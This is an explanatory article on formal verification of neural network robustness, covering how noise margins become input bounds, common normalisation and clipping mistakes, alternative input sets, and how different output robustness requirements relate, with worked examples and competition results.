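# Input-output properties with noise margins for testing neural network robustness: setting the bounds and reading the verdict

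## What a robustness property says and what a verifier does with it

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that aims to prove statements about what a trained neural network will output. Nearly all of these statements have the form "if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that set". In a robustness property, the input set is a small neighbourhood of one known input, and the output may change only a little, or not at all. Such properties are usually motivated by noise. A camera may return pixel values that are slightly off, or a speed sensor may read one per cent high, and people who rely on the network want to know that errors of this size cannot make its output unacceptable. An engineer writes down the property and gives it, together with the network, to a program called a verifier. The verifier proves the property, finds an input that breaks it, or reaches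 no conclusion.

### The network as a function

For these purposes a neural network is a function N that takes a list of n numbers and returns a list of m numbers. The inputs might be pixel brightnesses, or speeds and angles. The outputs might be a single steering command, or one score for each thing the picture could show. In between sit layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers, its weights, adds up the products and one further fixed number, its bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, an early verifier that coped with networks about ten times larger than its predecessors could, write a whole layer in one line:

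V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i)

Here V_i is the list of values in layer i, W_i its table of weights and B_i its list of biases. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the activation function max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training fixes the weights and biases, and a verifier treats them as constants.

A ReLU network is a function made of many linear pieces joined together. Each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero, so a network with k ReLUs has up to 2^k combinations to consider. Without the ReLUs, the network would be a single linear function, and almost any question about it would be easy to answer. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so in practice nobody expects a method that is fast on every case.

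A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, two ReLU units, one output and no biases:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 − h2

At the input (1.0, 0.5) the sums are 1.5 and 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and y = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. At (1.0, 2.0) the second sum is −1.0, so the second ReLU outputs zero and y is 3.0.

The small network above returns a quantity. A classifier returns a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits has ten logits, and it predicts 7 if the logit for "7" is the largest. Because the order of the logits matters more than their size, properties of classifiers look a little different from properties of networks like the small one.

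### From a general property to a local one

In general form, a property of a network N is the statement

for all x in X, N(x) is in Y

where X is the input set and Y the permitted output set. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, call membership of X the pre-condition and membership of Y the post-condition, terms they take over from the verification of ordinary programs. An equivalent way to put it, which Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, prefer, is that N(X), the set of all outputs the network can produce from X, must lie inside Y.

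X does not have to be small in a property of this form. The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) and the speeds of both aircraft, and outputs scores for five possible advisories. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the unmanned aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. An engineer could write this property because each input has a physical meaning and someone had already worked out what the system should do.

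This does not work for images, because nobody can list the pixel values that amount to "there is a pedestrian in the picture". Lemesle and colleagues point out that nobody can define correct classification for every input, since that is the task people train the network to do. The usual substitute is a weaker property, which takes one input whose treatment is known and requires nearby inputs to get the same treatment.

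This stand-in came out of a discovery by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it misclassify them. For every network and sample they studied, they found such a change, and it was hard to see by eye. The altered inputs are now called adversarial examples. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe obtaining a specification as a key challenge for verification. Engineers can write specifications for individual systems, as they did for ACAS Xu. But it is desirable for every network that small changes of input should not cause large jumps of output, and this requirement can be written without knowing what the inputs mean. Robustness became the standard property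 partly because it was the one everybody could write.

The local form needs three ingredients. There is a reference input x0, a noise margin ε that limits how far the input may move, and an output tolerance δ that limits how far the output may move in response:

for all x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, ‖N(x) − N(x0)‖ ≤ δ

The double bars stand for a measure of distance. Several are in use, the simplest being the largest change in any single value. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the definition in these symbols and note that "for all x" includes inputs that no data set contains, so a network cannot learn robustness from its examples alone. Papers use δ and ε differently, so readers have to check which is which. In the 2017 paper on adversarial robustness, δ is the margin on the input and ε is the tolerance on the output.

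For a classifier, the condition on the output is usually that the prediction stays the same. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express this as a single number, the logit of i0, the class predicted at x0, minus the largest logit among the other classes. The property holds when this number stays above zero throughout the neighbourhood. This condition is still a bound on outputs, but it doesn't require choosing a δ.

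For the small network, take x0 = (1.0, 0.5), where y = 1.0, and a noise margin of 0.1 on each input. The property reads:

if |x1 − 1.0| ≤ 0.1 and |x2 − 0.5| ≤ 0.1, then |y − 1.0| ≤ δ

The property is that if each input changes by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most δ. For a given δ, this is either true or false, even if no one finds out which.

### Three verdicts

A verifier returns one of three verdicts. True means it has proved the property for every input in the input set. False means it has found a counterexample, an input in the input set whose output lies outside the permitted output set. Unknown means it has done neither, because the method was too coarse to decide or time ran out.

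With δ = 0.05, the property of the small network is False, and (1.0, 0.55) is a counterexample. This input is within the margin, and the ReLU units return 1.55 and 0.45, so y = 1.1, which is 0.1 away from the reference output. Anyone can confirm this by running the network once, but no number of runs can confirm a True verdict, because it covers infinitely many inputs.

Tools name the verdicts differently. At VNN-COMP, the yearly international competition for neural network verifiers, the verifiers search for an input that violates the property, so "unsat" (no such input exists) means True and "sat" means False. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes the three verdicts as 1, −1 and 0.

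The time a verifier needs to reach a verdict can vary greatly, even for one network at one reference input. In their paper on adversarial robustness, Katz and colleagues checked an ACAS Xu network with the input margin fixed at 0.018 and three different output tolerances. At one of their five reference inputs, their verifier refuted the property with tolerance 0.01 in 5 seconds. Refuting it with 0.02 took a little over two hours, and proving it with 0.03 took more than ten. Those timings are from 2017 and today's tools are far faster, but the pattern makes sense because a badly broken property has counterexamples that are easy to find, while either verdict takes a long time close to the tolerance at which the answer flips.

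### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it returns True only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every property that holds. Soundness and completeness are independent. For example, a program that always returns Unknown is sound but useless, because it never proves a property.

The field puts the most weight on soundness. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct True or False and none for Unknown, but deducts 150 for a wrong answer. Lemesle and colleagues say "correct" where others say "sound", and apply it to both definite verdicts. Their tool PyRAT should return True or False only when that answer is mathematically certain, and Unknown otherwise. Soundness in this sense concerns the network as a mathematical function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that it need not carry over to the deployed program, which uses rounded arithmetic.

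Even a complete verifier returns Unknown if it reaches its time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it will always reach True or False given enough time. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), a study of two classifiers for use in space, the verifier Marabou got a conclusive result every time, but the networks had a single layer of ten units. The running time of complete methods can grow exponentially with network size, so users set a time limit.

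*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 as True and 1,182 as False. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, first searches for a counterexample, then tries a quick proof method that is sound but incomplete, and returns Unknown if that fails. It reached 1,007 False verdicts, about 85 per cent of the winner's count, but only 544 True ones, about 27 per cent. Part of the shortfall arises because SuperSimple took part in fewer of the benchmarks. Still, the imbalance indicates that simple tools find most of the counterexamples and that more elaborate methods mainly add proofs.

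### Why sampled noise is not enough

Instead of using a verifier, one could test the network by drawing random noise within the margin, adding it to x0 and checking whether the output stays in range, then repeating this a few thousand times. This would work fairly well on the small network, because a fine grid over two inputs leaves few gaps where a violation could be missed. It does not scale to networks with many inputs. The standard images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, and a grid with just two values per pixel has 2^784 points, roughly 10^236.

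Sampling random noise covers few of the possible inputs and, worse, tends to miss the harmful ones. For example, a unit might add up 784 inputs with weights of +1 and −1. If each input moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about √784 × ε, or 28ε. If each input moves by ε in its most harmful direction, which the same margin allows, the sum shifts by 784ε.

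Szegedy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units that made no errors when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 by a comparable measure made it misclassify every image. A test with sampled noise would have missed these errors. They describe adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by random sampling around an input.

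A directed search does much better than random draws, and most verifiers run one before they attempt a proof. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes in its survey of such methods that failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. SobolBox, another entrant in the 2026 competition, samples the input set, then uses optimisation to search for the most extreme outputs. If the range of outputs it finds contains no violation, it returns "unsat", the same answer a verifier gives after a proof. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The range comes only from inputs the tool has tried, so it can be too narrow and may miss a violation just outside it.

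Sampling is still useful for assessing a weaker kind of robustness. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes strict robustness, where no input in the neighbourhood changes the prediction, from probabilistic robustness, where the share of inputs that change it stays below a chosen limit. Random tests can estimate that share, which may be what an engineer cares about if the noise in service really is random. A network can do well on this measure while failing the strict property almost everywhere. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on random perturbations improved probabilistic robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero. If the noise may be systematic, or if someone may choose it, a small share of bad inputs is not enough assurance, and the property has to cover every input in the set.

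## From a reference input to bounds on every input value

A verifier needs the input set as explicit numbers. For most robustness properties, these are a lower and an upper bound for each input value, which a few lines of code can compute from the reference input x0 and the noise margin ε. However, a mistake in units can make the verifier check a different property from the one intended, and separate bounds describe some kinds of noise poorly.

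### The construction

Subtract ε from each value of x0 to get its lower bound, and add ε to get its upper bound. Where a bound falls outside the range the input can take, replace it with the end of that range. Engineers call this step clipping. Then convert both bounds to the units the network receives. If lo_i and hi_i are the smallest and largest valid values of input i, the bounds before conversion are

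l_i = max(x0_i − ε, lo_i)

u_i = min(x0_i + ε, hi_i)

For the small network, x0 = (1.0, 0.5) and ε = 0.1 give 0.9 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.1 and 0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6. These bounds form a square with sides of 0.2, centred on x0. If x2 could not exceed 0.55, its upper bound would drop to 0.55, and the square would become a rectangle with x0 off centre.

Clipping matters because many reference values are at the edge of their range. The background pixels of a handwritten digit are black, so they can only get brighter, and clipping removes half of their margin. Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for a language in which engineers write properties, expresses the clipped bounds as two conditions. Every element of the perturbation must lie between −ε and ε, and every pixel of the perturbed image must lie between 0 and 1. The network has to keep its prediction only for images that meet both conditions.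 Without the second, a verifier could return a counterexample with negative brightness, which no camera can produce.

### Why the usual input set is a box

With more than one input, "a change of at most ε" needs a definition of the size of a change. Write d for the list of differences x − x0. Three definitions, called norms, are in common use:

L∞: the largest of |d_1|, …, |d_n|

L2: √(d_1² + … + d_n²)

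L1: |d_1| + … + |d_n|

The largest difference is at most ε exactly when every difference is at most ε. An L∞ limit therefore splits into n separate conditions, one for each input, which together define a box. L1 and L2 limit the combined change across inputs, so if x1 moves by the full 0.1, x2 cannot move at all. For two inputs, the L2 set is a disc and the L1 set is a diamond, and both fit inside the L∞ square.

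The choice of norm determines which input changes the property covers. If both inputs of the small network rise by 0.1, the change has size 0.1 under L∞, about 0.14 under L2 and 0.2 under L1, so with ε = 0.1 only the L∞ property covers it. The unit h1 adds the two inputs, and its sum can range from 1.3 to 1.7 under L∞, from about 1.36 to 1.64 under L2, and from 1.4 to 1.6 under L1. The norms differ more as the number of inputs grows. In an image of 784 pixels, moving every pixel by ε is a change of size 28ε under L2 and 784ε under L1, so a margin means very little unless its norm is stated.

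Boxes are popular largely because they are convenient. *NLP Verification* (2024), a study of networks that classify sentences, compares three shapes for enclosing a group of points. The convex hull is the tightest convex shape around them, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A zonotope, a shape built by adding up line segments, can have slanted sides and requires much less computation. All leading verifiers accept boxes as input sets, but most do not accept zonotopes. Boxes also suit verifiers that rely on linear arithmetic better than discs do, because the L2 norm contains squares. For this reason, according to Vehicle, the verifier Marabou may be unable to handle specifications that use Euclidean distance (L2).

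An engineer who cares about L2 noise can still give the verifier the box with the same ε, because the disc lies inside the box and a proof for the box covers the disc. With hundreds of inputs, though, the box contains changes far larger than any the disc allows, and these may make the proof fail.

### Absolute and relative noise

The construction above uses absolute noise, meaning that the margin is the same whatever the reading. Relative noise makes the margin a fraction r of the reading:

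x0_i − r|x0_i| ≤ x_i ≤ x0_i + r|x0_i|

A speed sensor that may be wrong by one per cent has a range of 594 to 606 feet per second at a reading of 600, and 990 to 1,010 at a reading of 1,000. Bounds that widen with the reading suit errors of scale, such as those of a badly calibrated sensor that always reads slightly high. The formula uses the absolute value of x0_i because the lower bound would otherwise be above the upper one for negative readings.

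At a reading of zero, the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, so the property allows for no sensor error there. Suppose an input is the direction of another aircraft, with zero meaning straight ahead. Relative noise of five per cent then allows an error of nine degrees for an aircraft directly behind and none for one directly ahead, a pattern that seems unlikely in a real sensor.

Relative noise also depends on where the scale puts zero, which is often a matter of convention. Five per cent of 20 degrees Celsius is one degree, but five per cent of the same temperature in kelvin is almost fifteen. Many networks receive inputs shifted so that their average is zero. If the programmer applies relative noise after that shift, readings near the average get almost no noise. One remedy is a margin of the form a + r|x0_i|, where a is a fixed amount that remains when the reading is zero. Another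 is to use a percentage of the sensor's full range, which is a form of absolute noise.

A benchmark from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace gives perturbations as percentages. Its three networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings taken over a window of time. According to Ladner and colleagues, each robustness property starts from a randomly chosen test input and perturbs between 2 and 16 of the network's 400 to 800 inputs by 5 to 40 per cent. The description does not specify whether the percentage is of the reading or of something else, which would make a large difference for readings near zero.

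The other inputs in the Collins properties keep their reference values, so their lower and upper bounds are equal, and only a few inputs have wide bounds. This describes a handful of bad readings in an otherwise clean record, whereas the usual image property describes slight noise in every input. The competition benchmark for VGGNet-16, a large image classifier, contains both kinds, with properties that allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values.

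### Converting to the units the network receives

Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Before an image reaches the network, software commonly divides each value by 255, subtracts an average and divides the result by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. The bounds have to go through the same steps.

A pixel of brightness 250 with a margin of 8 has an unclipped range of 242 to 258, and clipping reduces the upper end to 255. With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the conversion runs as follows.

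| Scale | Lower bound | Reference | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness from 0 to 255 | 242 | 250 | 255 |
| Divided by 255 | 0.949 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Average subtracted, then divided by 0.25 | 1.796 | 1.922 | 2.000 |

The first division reduces a margin of 8 to 8/255, or about 0.031, and the second increases it to about 0.125. Subtracting the average shifts all three numbers equally, so it doesn't change the margin.

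A common mistake is to apply the margin of 0.031, which is correct on the scale from 0 to 1, to the normalised value of 1.922. The resulting bounds of 1.890 and 1.953 correspond to brightness levels of 248 and 252, so the verifier checks a margin of 2 instead of 8. A True verdict would be correct for these bounds, but the engineer would believe that the network tolerates four times as much noise as the verifier has proved. The opposite mistake, using 0.125 on the scale from 0 to 1, sets a margin of 32 brightness levels and will probably make a decent network look fragile.

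Clipping can go wrong in the same way. Valid pixels in this example run from −2 to 2 after normalisation. If the code still clips at 0 and 1, the pixel gets a lower bound of 1.796 and an upper bound of 1. No input satisfies both bounds, so the property is true of any network.

In colour images, red, green and blue often have their own averages and standard deviations, so one margin in brightness becomes three margins in the network's units. It is safer to make normalisation the first layer of the network and write the bounds in the original units. Otherwise, converting the finished bounds back to brightness levels takes a minute and exposes most normalisation errors.

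The scale of a published margin also needs checking. Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with ε = 1/255, and a traffic-sign benchmark with ε values of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. The traffic-sign margins are in brightness levels; on a scale from 0 to 1, a margin of 1 would cover every possible image.

The problem also arises with inputs other than images. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the quantities an engineer reasons about and the numbers a network takes in the "embedding gap". Someone who specifies a collision-avoidance system thinks in feet and radians, and translating these into network inputs is another step at which the property can come to differ from what its author meant.

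### What a box leaves out

A box lets each input value vary between its bounds independently of the others, so it often contains combinations of values that could never occur. A proof for the whole box still holds for every possible input in it, but an attempted proof may fail because of a combination that could never occur.

Correlated sensors are the simplest case. Suppose the two inputs of the small network come from sensors that share a power supply and drift up or down together by the same amount. The difference x1 − x2 then stays at 0.5, but the box lets this difference, which the unit h2 computes, range from 0.3 to 0.7. A better input set describes the drift with a single number t between −0.1 and 0.1, with x1 = 1.0 + t and x2 = 0.5 + t. An engineer can put these two equations in front of the network as an extra layer and give the verifier a one-dimensional box for t.

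Whole-number inputs cause a different mismatch. The pixel in the example above can take 14 values between 242 and 255, but the box also contains fractions such as 249.6. This hardly matters for brightness, where the steps are small, but it can matter a great deal for an input that means yes or no. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, SAT ReLU, whose networks encode logical formulas. Each input value stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), but the input set allows any value between 0 and 1. Because the input bounds don't exclude the values in between, the benchmark's designer gave each network an additional output that becomes positive when an input value lies strictly between 0 and 1. An input counts as a counterexample only if that output is zero or less.

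Physical laws rule out other combinations of input values. In a benchmark on electrical grids, the inputs are the active and reactive loads on the system, and the noise perturbs a load profile known to have a workable solution. The benchmark's proposers acknowledge that the perturbation does not exactly match physical laws, but they use it to see whether the network's predicted solution would badly violate the grid's constraints.

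The problem is most severe for images, where neighbouring pixels change together when the light fades or the camera shakes. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) notes that independent changes to pixels do not reproduce these patterns. A box can include many unrealistic images and still leave out realistic ones. If an image shifts sideways by one pixel, a point on the edge of a letter may go from black to white, far beyond a margin of 8, so a proof for that margin does not cover the shifted image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) notes that a sufficiently large neighbourhood might contain the images from a moved camera, but that it over-approximates them so badly that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove robustness.

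Ideally, a property would cover exactly the inputs the network will receive in service. Cordeiro and colleagues call this set the data manifold and observe that it usually has no precise mathematical definition. Several benchmarks try to approximate it more closely than a plain ε-box does.

### Boxes around paraphrases

For text, the bounds apply to a sentence's embedding, the list of numbers that software turns the sentence into before classifying it. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar numbers. A standard ε-box around an embedding is easy to define, but in one attempt reported in *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022), such a box was unlikely to contain even one other real sentence. The largest margin the verifier could prove was 0.001, while the closest points in the data set were about 0.05 apart.

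The safeNLP benchmark builds its boxes from paraphrases instead. One of its two networks decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully, and the other recognises medical questions. *NLP Verification* describes the method, which starts with a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and generates variants, for example by dropping a word, doubling a word or changing the tense. The original and all the variants are then embedded. The lower bound for each coordinate is its smallest value across these embeddings, and the upper bound is its largest. For example, the embeddings (0.2, 0.7), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.6) would give a box from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 0.7 in the second.

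This construction needs no ε. Each coordinate gets its own width from the data, and the original sentence need not lie at the centre of the box. The competition version has 30 coordinates per sentence and 1,080 properties. Each property requires the network to assign the positive class to every point in one box.

The smallest box around such a group of points can be mostly empty, for example when the embeddings lie along a diagonal line. *NLP Verification* reduces this empty space by first rotating the data so that the directions in which the embeddings vary most line up with the axes. A box can also contain a sentence of the wrong class, which would make the property false even for a perfect classifier. In that case, the method moves one side of the box inwards until that sentence is outside.

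Neither step changes the fact that most points in an embedding space correspond to no sentence. Even if a verifier proves the property for every box, the boxes might contain no sentences other than those used to build them. *NLP Verification* therefore also measures the share of a separate target set of paraphrases that falls inside the verified boxes.

### Input sets for a moving camera

MetaRoom is a benchmark for robots that recognise objects indoors. Its noise is a camera movement, either along one axis or around one. Its designers use a dense three-dimensional scan of each scene to work out what the camera would see from each nearby position. The lowest and highest values that each pixel takes during the movement become its bounds. The movements are tiny; Ladner and colleagues give examples of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees.

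Each pixel's bounds are realistic on their own, but the box lets the pixels vary independently, even though one number, the camera's position, determines all 5,376 input values. Suppose pixel A brightens from 0 to 1 and pixel B darkens from 1 to 0 as the camera moves from position 0 to position 1. The box gives both pixels the full range, so it includes an image in which both are white, which no camera position produces.

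Splitting the movement into smaller intervals tightens the bounds. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) does this for the range of a transformation, such as a rotation, and certifies each interval separately. With the two pixels above, cutting the movement in half gives two boxes whose combined area is half that of the original, and neither contains the all-white image. However, each interval requires its own verification problem.

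*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) considers distortions in which each pixel may shift by a limited distance. It first computes the tightest possible interval for each pixel's value. Intervals alone don't capture dependencies, so it then adds linear constraints that relate pixel values to the shifts.

Durand and colleagues do something similar for camera movements in front of a flat surface such as a road sign or a runway. They derive a formula that gives each pixel's value from the camera's position and angle. In one of their examples, a pixel on a stop sign goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns through ten degrees, so a plain interval for it would cover most of the brightness scale. They instead fit straight-line segments below and above the curve of the pixel's value at sampled angles. The curve might still cross a segment between samples, so they use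 a limit on how fast the pixel can change to calculate how far it could cross, and shift the segments outwards by that amount. The verifier receives bounds that depend on the angle, which exclude most images whose pixels would need different camera angles. The formula assumes that the scene is nearly flat and that nothing blocks the view.

For weather and lighting, *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* uses the convex hull of a set of images, meaning all their weighted averages. The convex hull of a clear photograph and a foggy one contains images with every intermediate amount of fog. The method does not capture a change of viewpoint, because an average of two photographs taken from different places looks like a double exposure, which neither camera position produces.

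### Noise that a network has learned

Some changes have no usable formula. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, let a second network supply one. They train a generative model G on pairs of original and altered images. G takes an image and a short list of numbers, the latent code, and produces an altered image. The input set is

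{ G(x0, μ(x0) + z·σ(x0)) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Here μ(x0) is the average latent code for the image x0 and σ(x0) is the typical spread around it, both computed by further networks. At z = 0 the model applies an average alteration, and larger values of z move away from it. (Wu and colleagues write δ for the radius.)

Wu and colleagues attach the generative model to the front of the classifier and treat the pair as one network, so the noise margin applies to z and the verifier does not need to handle this curved set of images directly. The competition's distribution-shift benchmark uses this arrangement for slanted handwritten digits. Its network has 792 inputs, 784 for the pixels of the fixed image and eight for the latent code.

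A radius in latent space has no physical unit, and its meaning depends on both the image and the generative model. Wu and colleagues tested a digit classifier on 100 images for each type of alteration. Their verifier proved robustness to slanting for 76 images at a radius of 0.1, but for only 4 at 0.2. For brightness, the counts were 99 and 96. The slant and brightness radii come from different generative models and aren't comparable, so these counts don't establish that the classifier copes better with brightness, though it may. The proof also doesn't cover strongly slanted digits if the generative model never learned to draw them.

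### Ranges with no reference input

The ACAS Xu properties set a range for each measurement directly, without using x0. One property covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching, and requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict". Its inputs are limited to a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost head-on), and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the unmanned aircraft and 960 for the intruder.

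This is still a box, and part of the construction carries over. "At least 980" has no upper bound, so the upper bound comes from the valid range, which ends at 1,200 for these networks. Another property deliberately fixes the relative heading at exactly zero, so that interval has zero width. A third covers intruders well off to either side, with directions from 0.7 to π radians or from −π to −0.7. A single box containing both ranges would also include aircraft straight ahead, so the input set consists of two boxes, and the verifier must prove the property for both.

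## From the network's output to bounds on what it may return

A property must also specify which outputs are permitted. This is usually an interval if the network returns a quantity, or a condition on the top class if the network is a classifier. The choice matters as much as the noise margin, because a network can satisfy one reasonable requirement and violate another over the same box of inputs.

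The small network is useful for comparing requirements because we can work out its exact output range with a line of algebra. On the square around (1.0, 0.5), both sums stay positive, so the ReLUs change nothing and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. Since x2 ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, y ranges from 0.8 to 1.2.

### Four requirements

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare four requirements that all go by the name of robustness. Each begins "for all x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε" and continues in its own way:

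Standard robustness: ‖N(x) − N(x0)‖ ≤ δ

Classification robustness: argmax N(x) = c

Strong classification robustness: N(x)_c ≥ η

Lipschitz robustness: ‖N(x) − N(x0)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x0‖

Here c is the correct class for x0, argmax picks the class with the highest score, and N(x)_c is the score of class c.

Standard robustness is the local property defined earlier, with output tolerance δ. If distance is the largest change in any single output, each output i must stay between N(x0)_i − δ and N(x0)_i + δ. For the small network, the property is True when δ is at least 0.2 and False otherwise.

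Classification robustness is the easiest of the four to explain because it doesn't require choosing a tolerance. With ten classes, it consists of nine comparisons, which require class c to score higher than each of the other classes.

Strong classification robustness came out of training. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each in a direction that improves the result, but the top class offers no such direction because it stays the same until it suddenly switches. The training method DL2 therefore uses a minimum score η for the right class, with η = 0.52. The scores here are probabilities, which a function called softmax computes from the logits y_1, …, y_m:

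softmax(y)_c = e^(y_c) / (e^(y_1) + … + e^(y_m))

Lipschitz robustness makes the tolerance proportional to the distance from x0, so an input very close to x0 must give an output very close to N(x0). The small network satisfies it with L = 2, since y = 2·x2 changes by at most twice the largest input change. Casadio and colleagues consider it the most desirable of the four but also the hardest to interpret. An engineer can say what a change in brightness or a change in probability means, but can rarely say how much the probability should be allowed to change per unit of brightness.

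### Which requirement implies which

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If the output moves by at most L times the input distance, and that distance is at most ε, then

‖N(x) − N(x0)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x0‖ ≤ L · ε

so the network satisfies standard robustness with δ = Lε. For the small network this gives 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which happens to be the exact answer.

The converse fails because a network can satisfy standard robustness with ε and δ yet need an L far larger than δ/ε. An example is the one-input network y = ReLU(20x) − ReLU(20x − 0.2) with reference input 0. Its output rises from 0 to 0.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.01, then stays at 0.2. It satisfies standard robustness with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, as the small network does, but it needs L = 20 instead of 2. Every ReLU network does have some finite L, because it consists of finitely many linear pieces.

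The rule δ = Lε is safe only if L is a true upper bound. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found a bug in an earlier program that computed such bounds. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then computed bounds that were far too small. It certified 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust to changes of size 1.58 under L2. Tobler and colleagues generated adversarial examples within that margin for 8,682 of the certified images.

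Standard robustness can also guarantee an unchanged class, provided the top class has enough of a lead. Suppose no logit moves by more than δ. At worst the top logit falls by δ while a rival rises by δ, so for every other class j

N(x)_c − N(x)_j ≥ N(x0)_c − N(x0)_j − 2δ

If the lead at x0 exceeds 2δ, the right-hand side is positive and the top class cannot change. In the small network, h1 and h2 can serve as the logits of two classes. At x0 they are 1.5 and 0.5, a lead of 1.0. Each moves by at most 0.2 within the square, so the lead cannot fall below 0.6.

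In fact it never falls below 0.8. The rule is pessimistic because it lets one logit fall and the other rise by the full amount at the same time, whereas an increase in x1 raises both logits equally. Tobler and colleagues avoid this by bounding the difference between two logits directly. Their program certifies a prediction if, for each rival j,

N(x0)_c − N(x0)_j > ε · L_cj

where L_cj limits how fast the difference between logits c and j can change per unit of input distance. To find L_cj, the program bounds the most that each layer's weights can stretch a distance under L2. A ReLU never increases a distance, so the program can multiply the layers' bounds together. For the small network the result is √2 × √2 = 2, so a margin of 0.1 can reduce the lead by at most 0.2.

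The inequality has to be strict. The earlier program certified any output whose scores were all equal, so Tobler and colleagues could obtain a certificate for any margin by searching for inputs that produced all zeros.

Without a condition on the lead, neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a blurry digit that a network classifies as a 7 with a probability of 51 per cent, narrowly ahead of 9. If a small perturbation lowers this probability to 49 per cent, the prediction flips to 9, although the probability has changed by only 2 percentage points. If the perturbation raises it to 91 per cent, the prediction is still 7, although the probability has changed by 40 points. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the first change satisfies standard robustness but violates classification robustness. The second does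 the reverse.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when η is above 0.5, because the probabilities add up to 1 and no other class can match the right one. This implication fails with η = 0.4, because probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 meet the minimum for the first class but give the second the highest probability. Classification robustness doesn't imply strong classification robustness with η = 0.52, because probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give the right class the highest probability but leave it below the minimum.

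Casadio and colleagues trained small networks with each requirement and used Marabou to check 200 test images per data set. They used ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10, with scores limited to between −100 and 100. The table shows the share of clothing images for which each property held.

| Training | Standard | Classification | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| For strong classification robustness | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
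| For standard robustness | 65.8% | 2.0% | 0% |
| For Lipschitz robustness | 100% | 34.0% | 0% |

The network trained for standard robustness shows that meeting a wide tolerance guarantees little about the class. With δ = 10, the 2δ rule guarantees an unchanged class only if the top score leads by more than 20 points. Casadio and colleagues conclude from the last row that training for a stronger property helps to verify a weaker one. That may be right, but their settings also make the Lipschitz requirement much stricter. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, it allows a change of 1, compared with 10 for standard robustness, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit comes from the requirement's form or its strictness.

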